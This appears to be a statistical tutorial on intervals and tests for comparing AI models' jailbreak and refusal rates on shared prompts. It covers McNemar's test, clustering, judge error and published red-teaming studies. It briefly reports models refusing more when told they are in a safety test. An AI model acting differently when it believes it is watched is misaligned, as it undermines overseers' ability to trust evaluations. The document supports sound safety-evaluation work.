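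The first probability is $\varphi$ times the second, whatever $\omega_i$ is. So if exactly one model answers a prompt, that model is A with probability $\varphi/(1+\varphi)$, for both weak and effective prompts. Among $m$ discordant prompts, the number that only A answers therefore has a binomial distribution with $m$ trials and probability $\varphi/(1+\varphi)$. If only A answers 7 of 8 discordant prompts, the estimated probability is 7/8 and the estimated odds ratio is 7.

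This resembles the conditioning behind Cornfield's interval, which removes one unknown baseline by fixing the total number of answers. Here every prompt has its own baseline, and fixing each prompt's total at 0, 1 or 2 removes them all. A total of 0 or 2 determines both outcomes, so the prompt adds no information about $\varphi$.

Many people are uneasy about discarding 92 of 100 prompts, especially when 91 of them are shared refusals that seem to show how similar the models are. Kartsonaki and Cox discuss this objection and conclude that discarding them seems inevitable if many of the baselines may be extreme. In the example with 84 hopeless prompts, the shared refusals on those prompts reflect only how weak the prompts are. An analyst who is willing to assume a limit on how much the baselines vary can recover some of the information in the concordant prompts.

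Discarding them can reduce precision. Kartsonaki and Cox compare the variance of the within-prompt estimate with that of an estimate based on the overall rates and rescaled by their formula, treating $\sigma$ as known. When the models are equal, the within-prompt estimate is at least as precise. At an odds ratio of about 7.4, its variance is 8% to 54% larger than that of the rescaled estimate. Those figures are for values of $\sigma$ up to 1, about half of what Van Doren and Ford estimated, and testers seldom know $\sigma$.

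The derivation also assumes that $\varphi$ is the same for every prompt. If one model is weak against role-play and the other against translated requests, no single $\varphi$ exists. The ratio of discordant counts still estimates an average of the values, with more weight on prompts that only B is likely to answer.

### Intervals from seven prompts against one

The Wald interval for the within-prompt odds ratio has the same form as Woolf's, but uses only the discordant counts:

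$$\ln\frac71\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac17+\frac11}.$$

This gives 0.86 to 56.9. Most other methods start with an interval for a single proportion, here 7 out of 8, and convert its limits $L$ and $U$ to the odds $L/(1-L)$ and $U/(1-U)$. The SAS guide notes that the resulting interval generally has the same properties as the interval for the proportion. The conversion doesn't affect coverage.

The Wilson interval contains every proportion $\theta$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from $\theta$ instead of from the data. For 7 out of 8 it runs from 0.529 to 0.978, which converts to odds of 1.12 and 43.6. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the exact interval for a proportion, and its limits come from binomial tail probabilities of 2.5% on each side. ratesci's *Paired contrasts*, a guide to an R package, lists several intervals for discordant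 counts of 1 and 7. The table gives them with A's odds on top, plus the Clopper-Pearson interval:

| Method | Within-prompt odds ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0.86 to 56.9 |
| Transformed Wilson | 1.12 to 43.6 |
| Skewness-corrected score | 1.10 to 130 |
| Transformed mid-P | 1.08 to 159 |
| Transformed Clopper-Pearson | 0.90 to 315 |

The upper limits range from 44 to 315, so eight discordant prompts barely constrain how much worse A could be. The lower limits are close together but fall on both sides of 1.

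### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the discordant prompts split more unevenly than a fair coin would explain. If the models are equally likely to answer, each discordant prompt is as likely to go one way as the other. With $b$ prompts that only A answers and $c$ that only B answers, the large-sample version of the test compares

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

with a standard normal distribution. For 7 against 1, $z$ is 2.12 and the p-value is 0.034. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities. A split of 7–1 or 8–0 in A's favour has probability 9/256, and doubling that gives a p-value of 0.070. The mid-P version subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/256, which leaves 0.039.

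The Wilson interval excludes 1 whenever the large-sample test gives a p-value below 0.05, and the mid-P and Clopper-Pearson intervals correspond in the same way to the mid-P and exact tests. The Wald interval matches none of these tests, and here it contains 1 although the large-sample test rejects equality. Fay shows that three common definitions of a two-sided exact p-value give the same result for McNemar's test, because a fair coin makes the distribution symmetric. The default interval in *exact2x2* therefore doesn't conflict with the exact test here, though such conflicts can arise with separate samples of different sizes.

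Fagerland and colleagues' example has the same discordant counts. In a study of 21 children, 1 had overreactive airways only before a stem cell transplant and 7 had them only afterwards. The p-values are again 0.034, 0.070 and 0.039, although the rates are 9.5% and 38% instead of 2% and 8%. None of these tests depends on how many children (12) or prompts (91) showed neither outcome.

To compare the versions, Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each wrongly rejects equality at the 5% level. They covered 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), rate and strength of dependence:

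| Version of McNemar's test | Mean error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large-sample | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Mid-P | 3.5% | 4.95% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Large-sample with continuity correction | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The mid-P test's false-positive rate never exceeded 5%, although this isn't guaranteed. The large-sample test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the combinations, but never by much. Fagerland and colleagues advise against using the exact and continuity-corrected tests in any situation, because both are so conservative that they miss real differences. R's mcnemar.test applies the continuity correction by default. In an example of Fay's with discordant counts of 9 and 2, the p-value is 0.070 with the correction and 0.035 without it.

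### Coverage of the within-prompt intervals

Agresti and Min's 2005 paper *Simple improved confidence intervals for comparing matched proportions* proposes transforming an interval for a single proportion, as most of the methods above do. We can calculate exactly how well such intervals work for a test like the invented one. If each of 100 independent prompts has a 7% chance of being answered only by A and a 1% chance of being answered only by B, the true within-prompt odds ratio is 7, and a test has eight discordant prompts on average.

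| Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Wald, counting undefined intervals as successes | 96.5% |
| Transformed Wilson | 96.0% |
| Transformed mid-P | 98.1% |
| Transformed Clopper-Pearson | 99.0% |

The Wald interval is undefined in 37% of these tests, nearly always because there is no prompt that only B answers. When it is defined, it contains the true value 94.5% of the time. That is good coverage, but the interval is undefined too often to be much use to a tester.

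With all four methods, almost all the misses come from upper limits that are too low. The upper limit is too low in 4.0% of tests for the Wilson interval and 1.9% for the mid-P interval, compared with the 2.5% a reader would expect.

This lopsidedness is relevant to a disagreement about which interval to use. In a comparison of methods for paired data, Fagerland and colleagues recommend the transformed Wilson and transformed mid-P intervals. Laud, whose work ratesci cites as under review in 2026, recommends the skewness-corrected score interval or mid-P. The score interval modifies the Wilson interval and is designed to miss equally often on each side, which the Wilson interval does not do. The Wilson interval is adequate and short for a tester who wants to know only whether the models differ. If the tester will use the upper limit to bound how much worse a new model could be, mid-P is safer,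 and both Fagerland and colleagues and Laud recommend it.

### When only one model has discordant prompts

Suppose both models answer 2 of the prompts, A alone answers another 6, and B answers none that A refuses. The within-prompt estimate is 6/0, which is infinite, and the Wald interval is undefined. The transformed intervals are still defined, with an infinite upper limit and lower limits of 1.56 for Wilson, 1.54 for mid-P and 1.18 for Clopper-Pearson. All three exclude 1, and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.031.

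Adding 0.5 to both discordant counts gives a much worse result. The Wald interval then runs from 0.73 to 231. It contains 1 even though all six discordant prompts differ in the same direction, and the data do not justify its upper limit.

With fewer prompts, the methods diverge. If all the discordant prompts favour one model, the Wilson interval excludes 1 once there are four of them, while mid-P needs five and Clopper-Pearson six. A Wilson interval based on four discordant prompts is somewhat suspect, because two equal models would split them 4–0 in one direction or the other one time in eight. The large-sample McNemar test, which matches the Wilson interval, keeps its overall error rate near 5% only because it produces fewer false alarms at other numbers of discordant prompts.

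The marginal odds ratio in this example is still 4.26, with an interval from 1.25 to 14.5, because B answered two prompts that A also answered. The interval's upper limit is finite because B's overall rate is well above zero, so the overall odds can't be too far apart. The within-prompt odds ratio still has an infinite upper limit because B answered no prompt that A refused, and without such a prompt the data don't limit how high A's relative odds could be on a given prompt. If there are no discordant prompts at all, the within-prompt interval runs from zero to infinity.

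## When prompts, answers or judgements are not independent

The intervals in the earlier sections, including those for shared prompts, treat each prompt as unrelated to the others. They are usually too narrow if a test contains several wordings of one request or several answers to one prompt.

Ignoring a positive correlation between two models on shared prompts makes the interval too wide, while ignoring clustering makes it too narrow, so the two errors can offset each other. In the invented test, allowing for the pairing cut the variance of the log odds ratio from 0.646 to 0.530. If clustering raised the paired variance by 22%, it would return to 0.646, and Woolf's interval, which ignores both, would happen to have the right width. A tester who then corrected only one error would give the interval the wrong width.

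### The design effect

Suppose that a test contains each request in $m$ wordings. Score an answer as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let $p$ be the model's true rate. Each score has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores of two wordings of the same request. The total score for one request then has variance

$$m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)=m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The first term on the left adds up the variances of the $m$ scores, and the second adds up the covariances between them. If the prompts were independent, the second term would be zero, so clustering multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this factor, the design effect, to Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and defines $\rho$ as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters.

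Suppose each model gets its own set of 20 requests in 5 wordings each, with $\rho=0.5$. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so each model's 100 prompts carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. Under the delta method, the variance of the log odds ratio is a weighted sum of the variances of the two rates, so it triples too, and the standard error should be 1.73 times as large. An uncorrected interval therefore extends only 1.96/1.73 = 1.13 true standard errors on each side of the estimate, and the nominal 95% interval has roughly 74% coverage under a normal approximation. If A answers 8 of its 100 prompts and B answers 2 of its 100, the corrected interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.28 to 65, instead of from 0.88 to 20.6.

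Exact intervals fail in the same way, because their probabilities also assume independent prompts. Take an extreme case in which all five wordings of a request always give the same result and both models have a true rate of 50%. The exact conditional interval then misses the true odds ratio of 1 whenever the two counts differ by 15 or more out of 100 prompts, which is a difference of only three requests. This happens in 43% of tests, so the interval has 57% coverage instead of the 95% it is supposed to guarantee.

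At low rates, clustering also produces more empty cells. A model with a true rate of 2% answers none of 100 independent prompts in 13% of tests. With 20 requests in 5 wordings each and $\rho=0.5$, this rises to about 40% under the beta-binomial distribution, which gives each request its own rate. A binomial formula with the effective sample size of 33 prompts gives 51%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends the beta-binomial because the design effect describes only the variance, so putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula is a rough approximation. The extra empty cells can also hide the loss of coverage, since coverage calculations for Woolf's interval usually count undefined intervals as successes.

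### Clustered prompts that both models answer

With shared prompts, the correlation that matters is that of the difference between the models. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the scores of A and B on prompt $i$, and define

$$d_i=\frac{x_i}{p_A(1-p_A)}-\frac{y_i}{p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

The variance of the marginal log odds ratio is then approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho_d],$$

where $\rho_d$ is the correlation of $d$ between wordings of one request. The fraction accounts for the pairing and the bracket for the clustering. If some requests are more effective than others on both models alike, much of that variation cancels and $\rho_d$ is small. If A is weak against some requests and B against others, $\rho_d$ can be large.

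The ordinary $\rho$ is the wrong correction for comparing models that answered the same prompts. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. *Who Gets Named* notes that this factor would correct comparisons between the models in the wrong direction, because having every model answer every prompt makes those comparisons more precise.

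Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how strongly the differences between two models' scores correlate within subjects on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each pair of neighbours among the ten best models, Kotawala calculated how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 percentage points, and 432 independent questions would be enough. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036 for this pair, but subjects average about 859 questions, so the design effect is 31.5 and the required number rises to 13,621. For ranks five and six, it rises from 5,786 to 39,009. The test is too small for four of the nine pairs if the questions are independent, and for six if they cluster by subject.

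The median correlation across the nine pairs was 0.001, so a few pairs account for most of the change. Fourteen clusters is a small number, but when Kotawala resampled the subjects, five or six pairs were unresolved in 99.9% of resamples. Changing the definition of a cluster had a larger effect. Splitting each subject in two left five pairs unresolved, and grouping the questions by difficulty left nine. Safety testers also have to choose how to define a cluster, since jailbreak prompts can cluster by request, technique and topic.

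### Repeated answers, and which prompts the result is about

Chat models usually give varying answers to the same prompt, so testers often collect several. These answers also form a cluster. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a median correlation of about 0.75 between repeated runs, based on six models and nine benchmarks with five runs each.

A test with $m$ answers to each of $n$ prompts is equivalent to $nm/[1+(m-1)\rho]$ independent answers, where $\rho$ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0.75, five answers to each of 100 prompts are equivalent to 125 independent answers, and adding more answers per prompt cannot raise that above 100/0.75 = 133. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the same formula for repeated comparisons of two systems, with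 $\rho$ calculated from the paired differences. Arawjo's benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the correlation for harmful prompts could be quite different.

These figures apply when the 100 prompts are a sample and the tester wants to know about a wider population of prompts. A tester may instead care only about these 100, for example because every new model has to pass them. The prompts are then fixed, and only the randomness of the answers remains. The variance of a model's observed rate is

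$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]\ \text{for a population of prompts,}\qquad \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{m}\ \text{for fixed prompts.}$$

With 100 prompts, five answers each and $\rho=0.75$, the interval for fixed prompts should be a quarter as wide as the one for the population. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives an interval half as wide as it should be for the population and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed prompts.

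Kotawala assumes that the test items are drawn from a larger population, and notes that otherwise the gap on exactly these items is fixed and needs no hypothesis test. That is true of one recorded set of answers, but asking the models the same items again can give a different gap. Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, collected one answer per condition with the models' randomness set to zero, and state that their results therefore don't describe variation over repeated answers. That variation can be large. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, their language-model grader counted no successes with one answer per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 answers each.

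Safety testers choose or write their prompts instead of drawing them at random, so the wider population of prompts is often poorly defined. The interval then describes hypothetical prompts like the ones tested. This is still usually closer to what readers want to know than a result for the test set alone, since attackers won't restrict themselves to those prompts.

Sampling several answers per prompt also makes it easy to confuse counts of prompts with counts of responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 is a count of prompts, so it can't be the numerator of a rate per response. That rate can't be calculated from the published figures.

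Clustering doesn't always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Arena, where people write a prompt and compare two models' answers. Prompts rarely repeat, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the variance practically unchanged for every pair of models.

### Methods for clustered data

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions in clusters. Each cluster had its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate $\theta$:

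$$\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\big(\delta\theta,\ \delta(1-\theta)\big).$$

The correlation within clusters is $1/(1+\delta)$. Given how they drew $\delta$, this correlation was above 0.59 in half of the simulations, so the clustering was strong. They then checked how often intervals at 95% and other levels contained $\theta$. None of the methods that assume independence, including the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, had the right coverage. Neither did a normal interval with a clustered standard error. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Its prior matched the distribution that generated the data, as in their comparison of two models. The experiment also concerned one model's rate, not an odds ratio.

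A small example shows why having few clusters causes problems. Suppose each model gets its own 20 requests, each in 5 wordings, and A's 8 answers come from two requests and B's 2 from one.

The cluster bootstrap draws 20 requests with replacement, keeps all the wordings of each, recalculates the odds ratio and repeats this thousands of times. *Who Gets Named* resamples whole prompts 10,000 times. In the example, 36% of resamples leave out the only request that B answered, and 12% leave out both of the requests that A answered. The middle 95% of the resampled odds ratios therefore runs from zero to infinity. An interval this wide is disappointing but reasonable, because only three requests produced any answers.

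A cluster-robust standard error adds up the results' deviations from the model's average within each cluster, then squares each sum. For the same data it gives an interval of 0.38 to 48, wider than Woolf's but much narrower than the bootstrap's. The narrower interval relies on a normal approximation, which needs many clusters. *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations* (2026), which examines regional economic data, warns that such standard errors can be inaccurate with few clusters, and uses a correction called HC3 that gives more weight to influential clusters. This was less of a problem for Leelar and colleagues, who had 304 database questions as clusters. They used McNemar's exact test for their main comparisons and checked the results with generalised estimating equations, a form of regression with cluster-robust standard errors.

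Mixed-effects logistic regression, which Van Doren and Ford used in their red-teaming study, gives each prompt or request its own baseline. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) fits such a model with a baseline for each prompt and reports odds ratios with 95% Wald intervals. These are within-prompt odds ratios, whereas generalised estimating equations without further covariates estimate the marginal odds ratio. Switching between the two methods to handle clustering therefore also changes which odds ratio is estimated.

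A separate baseline for each request allows some requests to be more effective than others, but still assumes that the odds ratio between the models is the same for all of them. If the odds ratio varies between requests, the regression needs another term for that variation, or its interval will still be too narrow for new requests. Twenty requests, most of which get no answers, provide too little data to estimate either kind of variation well.

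Bayesian hierarchical models have the same structure plus a prior for each unknown. They give finite intervals even with few clusters, but the prior then partly determines those intervals. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for each coefficient. If the coefficient is the log odds ratio between two models, this prior puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between 1/19 and 19. The prior is harmless for most comparisons, but it would pull the estimate down sharply if one model answered 10% of prompts and the other 0.1%, where the true odds ratio is 111.

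The simplest remedy is to count each request once, as a success if any of its wordings works. If the requests are independent, the results are too, and exact intervals again have at least their stated coverage. However, the sample is smaller, and the rate now measures the share of requests that succeed under at least one wording. In the example, 8 of 100 against 2 of 100 becomes 2 of 20 against 1 of 20, and the odds ratio falls from 4.26 to 2.1.

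### Judge error moves the estimate itself

Clustering mainly affects the width of an interval. Errors by the judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a jailbreak, shift its centre. Let $t$ be the share of real jailbreaks that the judge flags and $f$ the share of refusals that it flags wrongly. Nguyen and colleagues give the rate that the judge will report:

$$p_{\text{observed}}=t\,p+f(1-p).$$

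Suppose models A and B have true jailbreak rates of 8% and 2%, and the judge catches every jailbreak but also flags 5% of refusals as jailbreaks. It will report 8% + 5% × 92% = 12.6% for A and 2% + 5% × 98% = 6.9% for B, which lowers the odds ratio from 4.26 to 1.95. Adding prompts narrows the interval around this wrong value, so the interval is less likely to contain the true odds ratio. Woolf's interval contains it in roughly 65% of tests with 100 independent prompts per model, and almost never with 1,000.

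Missed jailbreaks distort the odds ratio much less at these rates. If the judge never mistakes a refusal for a jailbreak but misses a fifth of the jailbreaks, the reported rates are 6.4% and 1.6%, and the odds ratio is 4.21. Errors that differ between the models are the most serious, because they can reverse the ranking. If the judge catches every jailbreak but wrongly flags 1% of A's refusals and 9% of B's as jailbreaks, the odds ratio is 0.81, and B appears easier to jailbreak than A.

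Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on eight jailbreak methods, three models and 50 requests. On average, the attack success rate was 68.3% according to a check for stock refusal phrases, 20.0% according to a trained classifier and 26.8% according to a language model that graded the answers. Averaging their results for each model shows what this does to a comparison:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna | Odds ratio, Vicuna to Llama 2 |
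|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% | 8.1 |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% | 2.2 |
| Language-model grader | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 8.1 |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the odds ratio varies almost fourfold. The first and third judges both give an odds ratio of 8.1, but only by coincidence, as their rates are far apart. No judge was consistently the strictest. For one jailbreak method, the classifier counted no successes and the grader counted 56 out of 150, while for another the classifier counted 94 and the grader 4. Nguyen and colleagues point out that such disagreement doesn't prove that any judge is wrong, because the judges may define success differently. Identifying errors requires separate reference labels for individual responses.

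Repeated attempts amplify false positives. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if no attempt worked, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, would still count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 attempts at each. Asking the judge for several verdicts on the same response helps less than independent verdicts would, because the judge may repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the design effect to repeated verdicts. It calculates the correlation separately for responses that are truly correct and truly incorrect, since pooling them would make an accurate judge's consistent verdicts look like correlated errors.

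If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-f}{t-f}.$$

In practice they are estimates. Suppose people check 100 refusals and find 5 wrongly flagged. The Wilson interval for $f$ then runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, which includes B's observed rate of 6.9%. All of B's apparent jailbreaks could therefore be false positives, so the data no longer put an upper limit on the odds ratio.

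Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error from a random sample with human labels, corrects for it and includes the uncertainty of the correction in the interval. In one demonstration, six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. The models' average score agreed well enough with human raters to meet a common standard for "substantial agreement", but an ordinary test on that score found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. When the choice of essays to label was randomly repeated 300 times, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5.0% of the repeats.

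For yes-or-no outcomes, Arawjo validated the corrected tests only for differences between rates, not for odds ratios. Arawjo also advises at least 30 human labels per condition, but a random sample of 30 responses from a model with a 2% jailbreak rate has a 55% chance of containing no jailbreaks. In a test as small as the invented example, people can instead read every response the judge flags, which would be about 20 in the example with 5% false positives. This removes the false positives. The jailbreaks the judge misses barely change the odds ratio if the judge misses the same share for both models.

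## Whether to report an odds-ratio interval for a paired safety test

Most AI papers report no interval at all. Arawjo cites a review of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Government agencies have begun to ask for confidence intervals, as NIST, the US standards agency, does in a 2026 working draft, but Arawjo finds that such guidance often doesn't specify a method. Safety papers that do compare models statistically use a variety of methods, and some don't account for every model having answered the same prompts.

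### How papers from 2025 and 2026 compare rates

*Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) sent the same 200 jailbreak prompts to four models and compared their success rates with two-proportion z-tests, which assume separate samples. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) gave seven models the same 250 prompts and used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranked values from two separate groups. For yes-or-no outcomes, this test is nearly equivalent to a two-proportion test.

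In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran 100 jailbreak prompts on six models, with and without defences, and used chi-squared tests. They say these tests treat prompts as independent and "are therefore unpaired", but independence between prompts doesn't make a test unpaired. McNemar's test, which is paired, also treats different prompts as independent, but it allows two results on the same prompt to be related.

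Ignoring the pairing doesn't always change the verdict. The published totals leave open how the results pair up, but they set limits. For example, Pratap and colleagues found that a defence called SmoothLLM lowered the success rate against the model Granite from 56 to 49 prompts out of 100. At one extreme, the defence stopped 7 attacks and let no new ones through. At the other, it stopped 51 and let 44 new ones through. The table gives the exact McNemar p-value at both extremes for this comparison and three others:

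| Comparison | Successes | Published p-value | Lowest and highest possible paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ntais: GPT-OSS and GPT-4 | 162 and 133 of 200 | 0.001 | below 0.001 and 0.006 |
| Ntais: GPT-OSS and Llama 3 | 162 and 159 of 200 | 0.67 | 0.25 and 0.82 |
| Niloy and Rahaman: Llama-3.1 and Llama-3 | 46 and 43 of 250 | 0.73 | 0.25 and 0.83 |
| Pratap and colleagues: Granite without and with SmoothLLM | 56 and 49 of 100 | 0.32 | 0.016 and 0.54 |

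No possible pairing would change the conclusion of the comparisons by Ntais and by Niloy and Rahaman, but the pairing could matter for SmoothLLM. Pratap and colleagues report that its improvement is not significant, but it would be significant at the 5% level if the defence rarely let through an attack that had failed without it. They have released the individual records, which would show whether the improvement is significant.

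Niloy and Rahaman also compared all 21 pairs of models without correcting for the number of tests, and found 14 significant differences. If all the models were equally vulnerable, about one of the 21 tests would be significant by chance. For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each interval so that they all contain their true values 95% of the time. With 21 comparisons, the correction raises each interval's level to 99.76%, which makes a Wald interval about 55% wider.

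Other papers do use McNemar's test. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked small models harmless questions on legal topics with and without an opening such as "I'm a defense lawyer". Using McNemar's test with a correction for multiple comparisons, they found that the opening raised refusals in three of the four models. They repeated the test on 1,652 paragraphs from 200 court judgments. McNemar's test ignores the clustering of paragraphs within judgments, but some effects were too large for this to matter much. For example, Llama 3.1's refusal rate on the English paragraphs rose from 18.8% to 69.0%.

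Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, tested whether models refuse more when told they are taking a safety test. They used McNemar's test to compare pairs of conditions, and estimated odds ratios with generalised estimating equations that group the responses to each prompt. They reported their headline results in percentage points. Explicitly telling models that the conversation was a test raised refusals of harmful prompts by 13.8 points on average.

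*The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) features odds ratios more prominently. Lyu and colleagues asked six AI systems to write messages justifying digital abuse, and varied the victim's relationship to the abuser. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 30 of 320 requests when the victim was a spouse or live-in partner, and with 1 of 320 when the victim was a stranger. They report an odds ratio of 36.92 from a logistic regression, and argue that Claude treats the two relationships as "belonging to different governance regimes".

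The size of that odds ratio depends heavily on the one request about a stranger that the model answered. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 33, and one more such answer would have halved it to 16. Woolf's interval for the raw counts runs from 4.5 to 244, which is probably too narrow because the 320 requests in each group are 64 scenarios in five wordings each. The evidence for a difference is strong, but the data give little indication of whether it is fivefold or a hundredfold. Lyu and colleagues provide better evidence from a separate test of 300 matched pairs of requests, where the model complied 10.8 times as often when the victim was an intimate partner. That test deliberately favoured kinds of request that had got through before, so the ratio may not hold for requests in general.

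### Four published comparisons with all their counts

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, makes it possible to check what odds ratios would add. The study put the same 100 harmful requests to four models in English and Somali. It therefore compares languages instead of models, but the data have the same paired structure. Dahir gives the refusal rates, the difference between them with a paired bootstrap interval, an exact McNemar test and the discordant counts. The rest of each table follows by subtraction:

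| Model | Refused in both | English only | Somali only | Neither | Difference | Marginal odds ratio | Within-prompt odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 1 | 82 | 4 | 13 | 78 points | 93 | 20.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 71 points | 72 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 93 points | infinite | infinite |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 points | infinite | infinite |

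In Somali, Llama refused 7 of the requests and Gemma refused 60, but both odds ratios are infinite for each model because it refused every request in English. The exact within-prompt intervals start at 25 for Llama and 10 for Gemma and have no upper limit, so they overlap. Dahir's intervals for the difference in refusal rate between English and Somali are far apart, at 88 to 98 points for Llama and 31 to 50 points for Gemma.

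Aya's within-prompt odds ratio is also closer to 1 than its marginal odds ratio (20.5 against 93), whereas with shared prompts it is usually further away. This happens because Aya refused only five requests in Somali, and four of those were among the 17 it did not refuse in English. A reader who saw only one of these odds ratios could not work out the other.

### What 4.26, 7 and "6 per 100" tell a reader

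In the invented test, model A answers 8 of 100 harmful prompts and model B answers 2. Readers can understand a difference of 6 prompts per 100 without explanation. The marginal odds ratio of 4.26 compares the models' overall odds, and the within-prompt odds ratio of 7 compares their odds on the same prompt. Few readers think in odds, so an odds ratio needs some other advantage to be worth reporting.

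One advantage of an odds ratio is that it can describe changes near 0% or 100%, where there is a limit to how far a rate can move in percentage points. In the study by Garg and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B already refused 93.0% of harmful prompts in Kannada, so telling it about the test could add at most 7 points. In Kannada and Telugu, its refusals of harmful prompts rose no more in percentage points than its refusals of harmless ones, unlike in most other model and language combinations. On the odds scale, the effect was larger for harmful prompts in all four models. A rise from 91.5% to 98% and a rise from 50% to 56.5% are both 6.5 points, but the odds ratios are 4.6 and 1.3. The larger ratio reflects a real change, since the share of harmful prompts that get through falls from 8.5% to 2%.

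Odds ratios are convenient for fitting a regression, which usually assumes that switching AI models has the same effect on every prompt, whatever the prompt's baseline rate. Adding 6 points to 97% gives an impossible rate, as does multiplying 40% by 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 always gives a possible rate, turning 40% into 73% and 97% into 99.2%. But an analyst who fits the regression this way doesn't have to report an odds ratio. They can use it to predict both AI models' rates on every prompt, average the predictions for each model and report the difference.

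The difference also depends on how many prompts in the test neither model ever answers. As described earlier, the invented test has 84 such prompts and 16 that both models have a real chance of answering. If the testers dropped 42 of the 84, the expected counts would be 8 and 2 answers out of 58. The difference would rise from 6 to 10 per 100 and the marginal odds ratio from 4.26 to 4.48, but the within-prompt odds ratio would still be 7. This stability is a good reason to prefer the within-prompt odds ratio when comparing results from different prompt sets, provided that it is about the same on every prompt. The ratio of rates would also stay the same, at 4, and is easier to understand.

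The most serious objection is that readers mistake odds ratios for ratios of rates. The two can differ greatly when rates are high, as in the earlier comparison of OpenAI's models. If both rates are below 10% and A's is higher, the odds ratio is at most about 11% above the ratio of rates. In the figures from Lyu and colleagues, the ratio of rates is 30 and the raw odds ratio is 33.

Even when both overall rates are low, the within-prompt odds ratio may not approximate the ratio of rates. In the invented test, both rates are below 10%, but the odds ratio is 7 and the ratio of rates is 4. The approximation holds only if the rate is low on each prompt that either model might answer, and A's rate is 50% on the 16 effective prompts. Jailbreak tests often mix prompts that nearly always fail with prompts that often work, so the overall rate can be low while the rate on some prompts is high.

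An odds ratio gives the same comparison whether testers count answers or refusals, but only if every response is one or the other. Dahir's judge had a third category, "unclear", for responses that were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, and Aya gave 91 of these in Somali. Aya's odds of refusing were 93 times as high in English as in Somali, which makes it look much safer in English. But it also gave 17 harmful answers in English and 4 in Somali, so its odds of giving one were 4.9 times as high in English, which makes it look less safe in English. A report needs to state which outcome it counts and how it classified the unclear responses.

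### Does the interval cover as stated?

Earlier calculations found that Woolf's interval usually covers too much for separate samples. A paired test needs the version with a covariance term, whose coverage must be calculated separately. Suppose the true probabilities match the invented test, with a 1% chance that both models answer a prompt, 7% that only A does and 1% that only B does. With 100 independent prompts, the interval for the marginal odds ratio has an exact coverage of about 96% if undefined intervals count as successes, and 95.6% among tests where the formula gives an answer. The old reputation of logit intervals for covering too little is therefore no reason to avoid this one at these rates.

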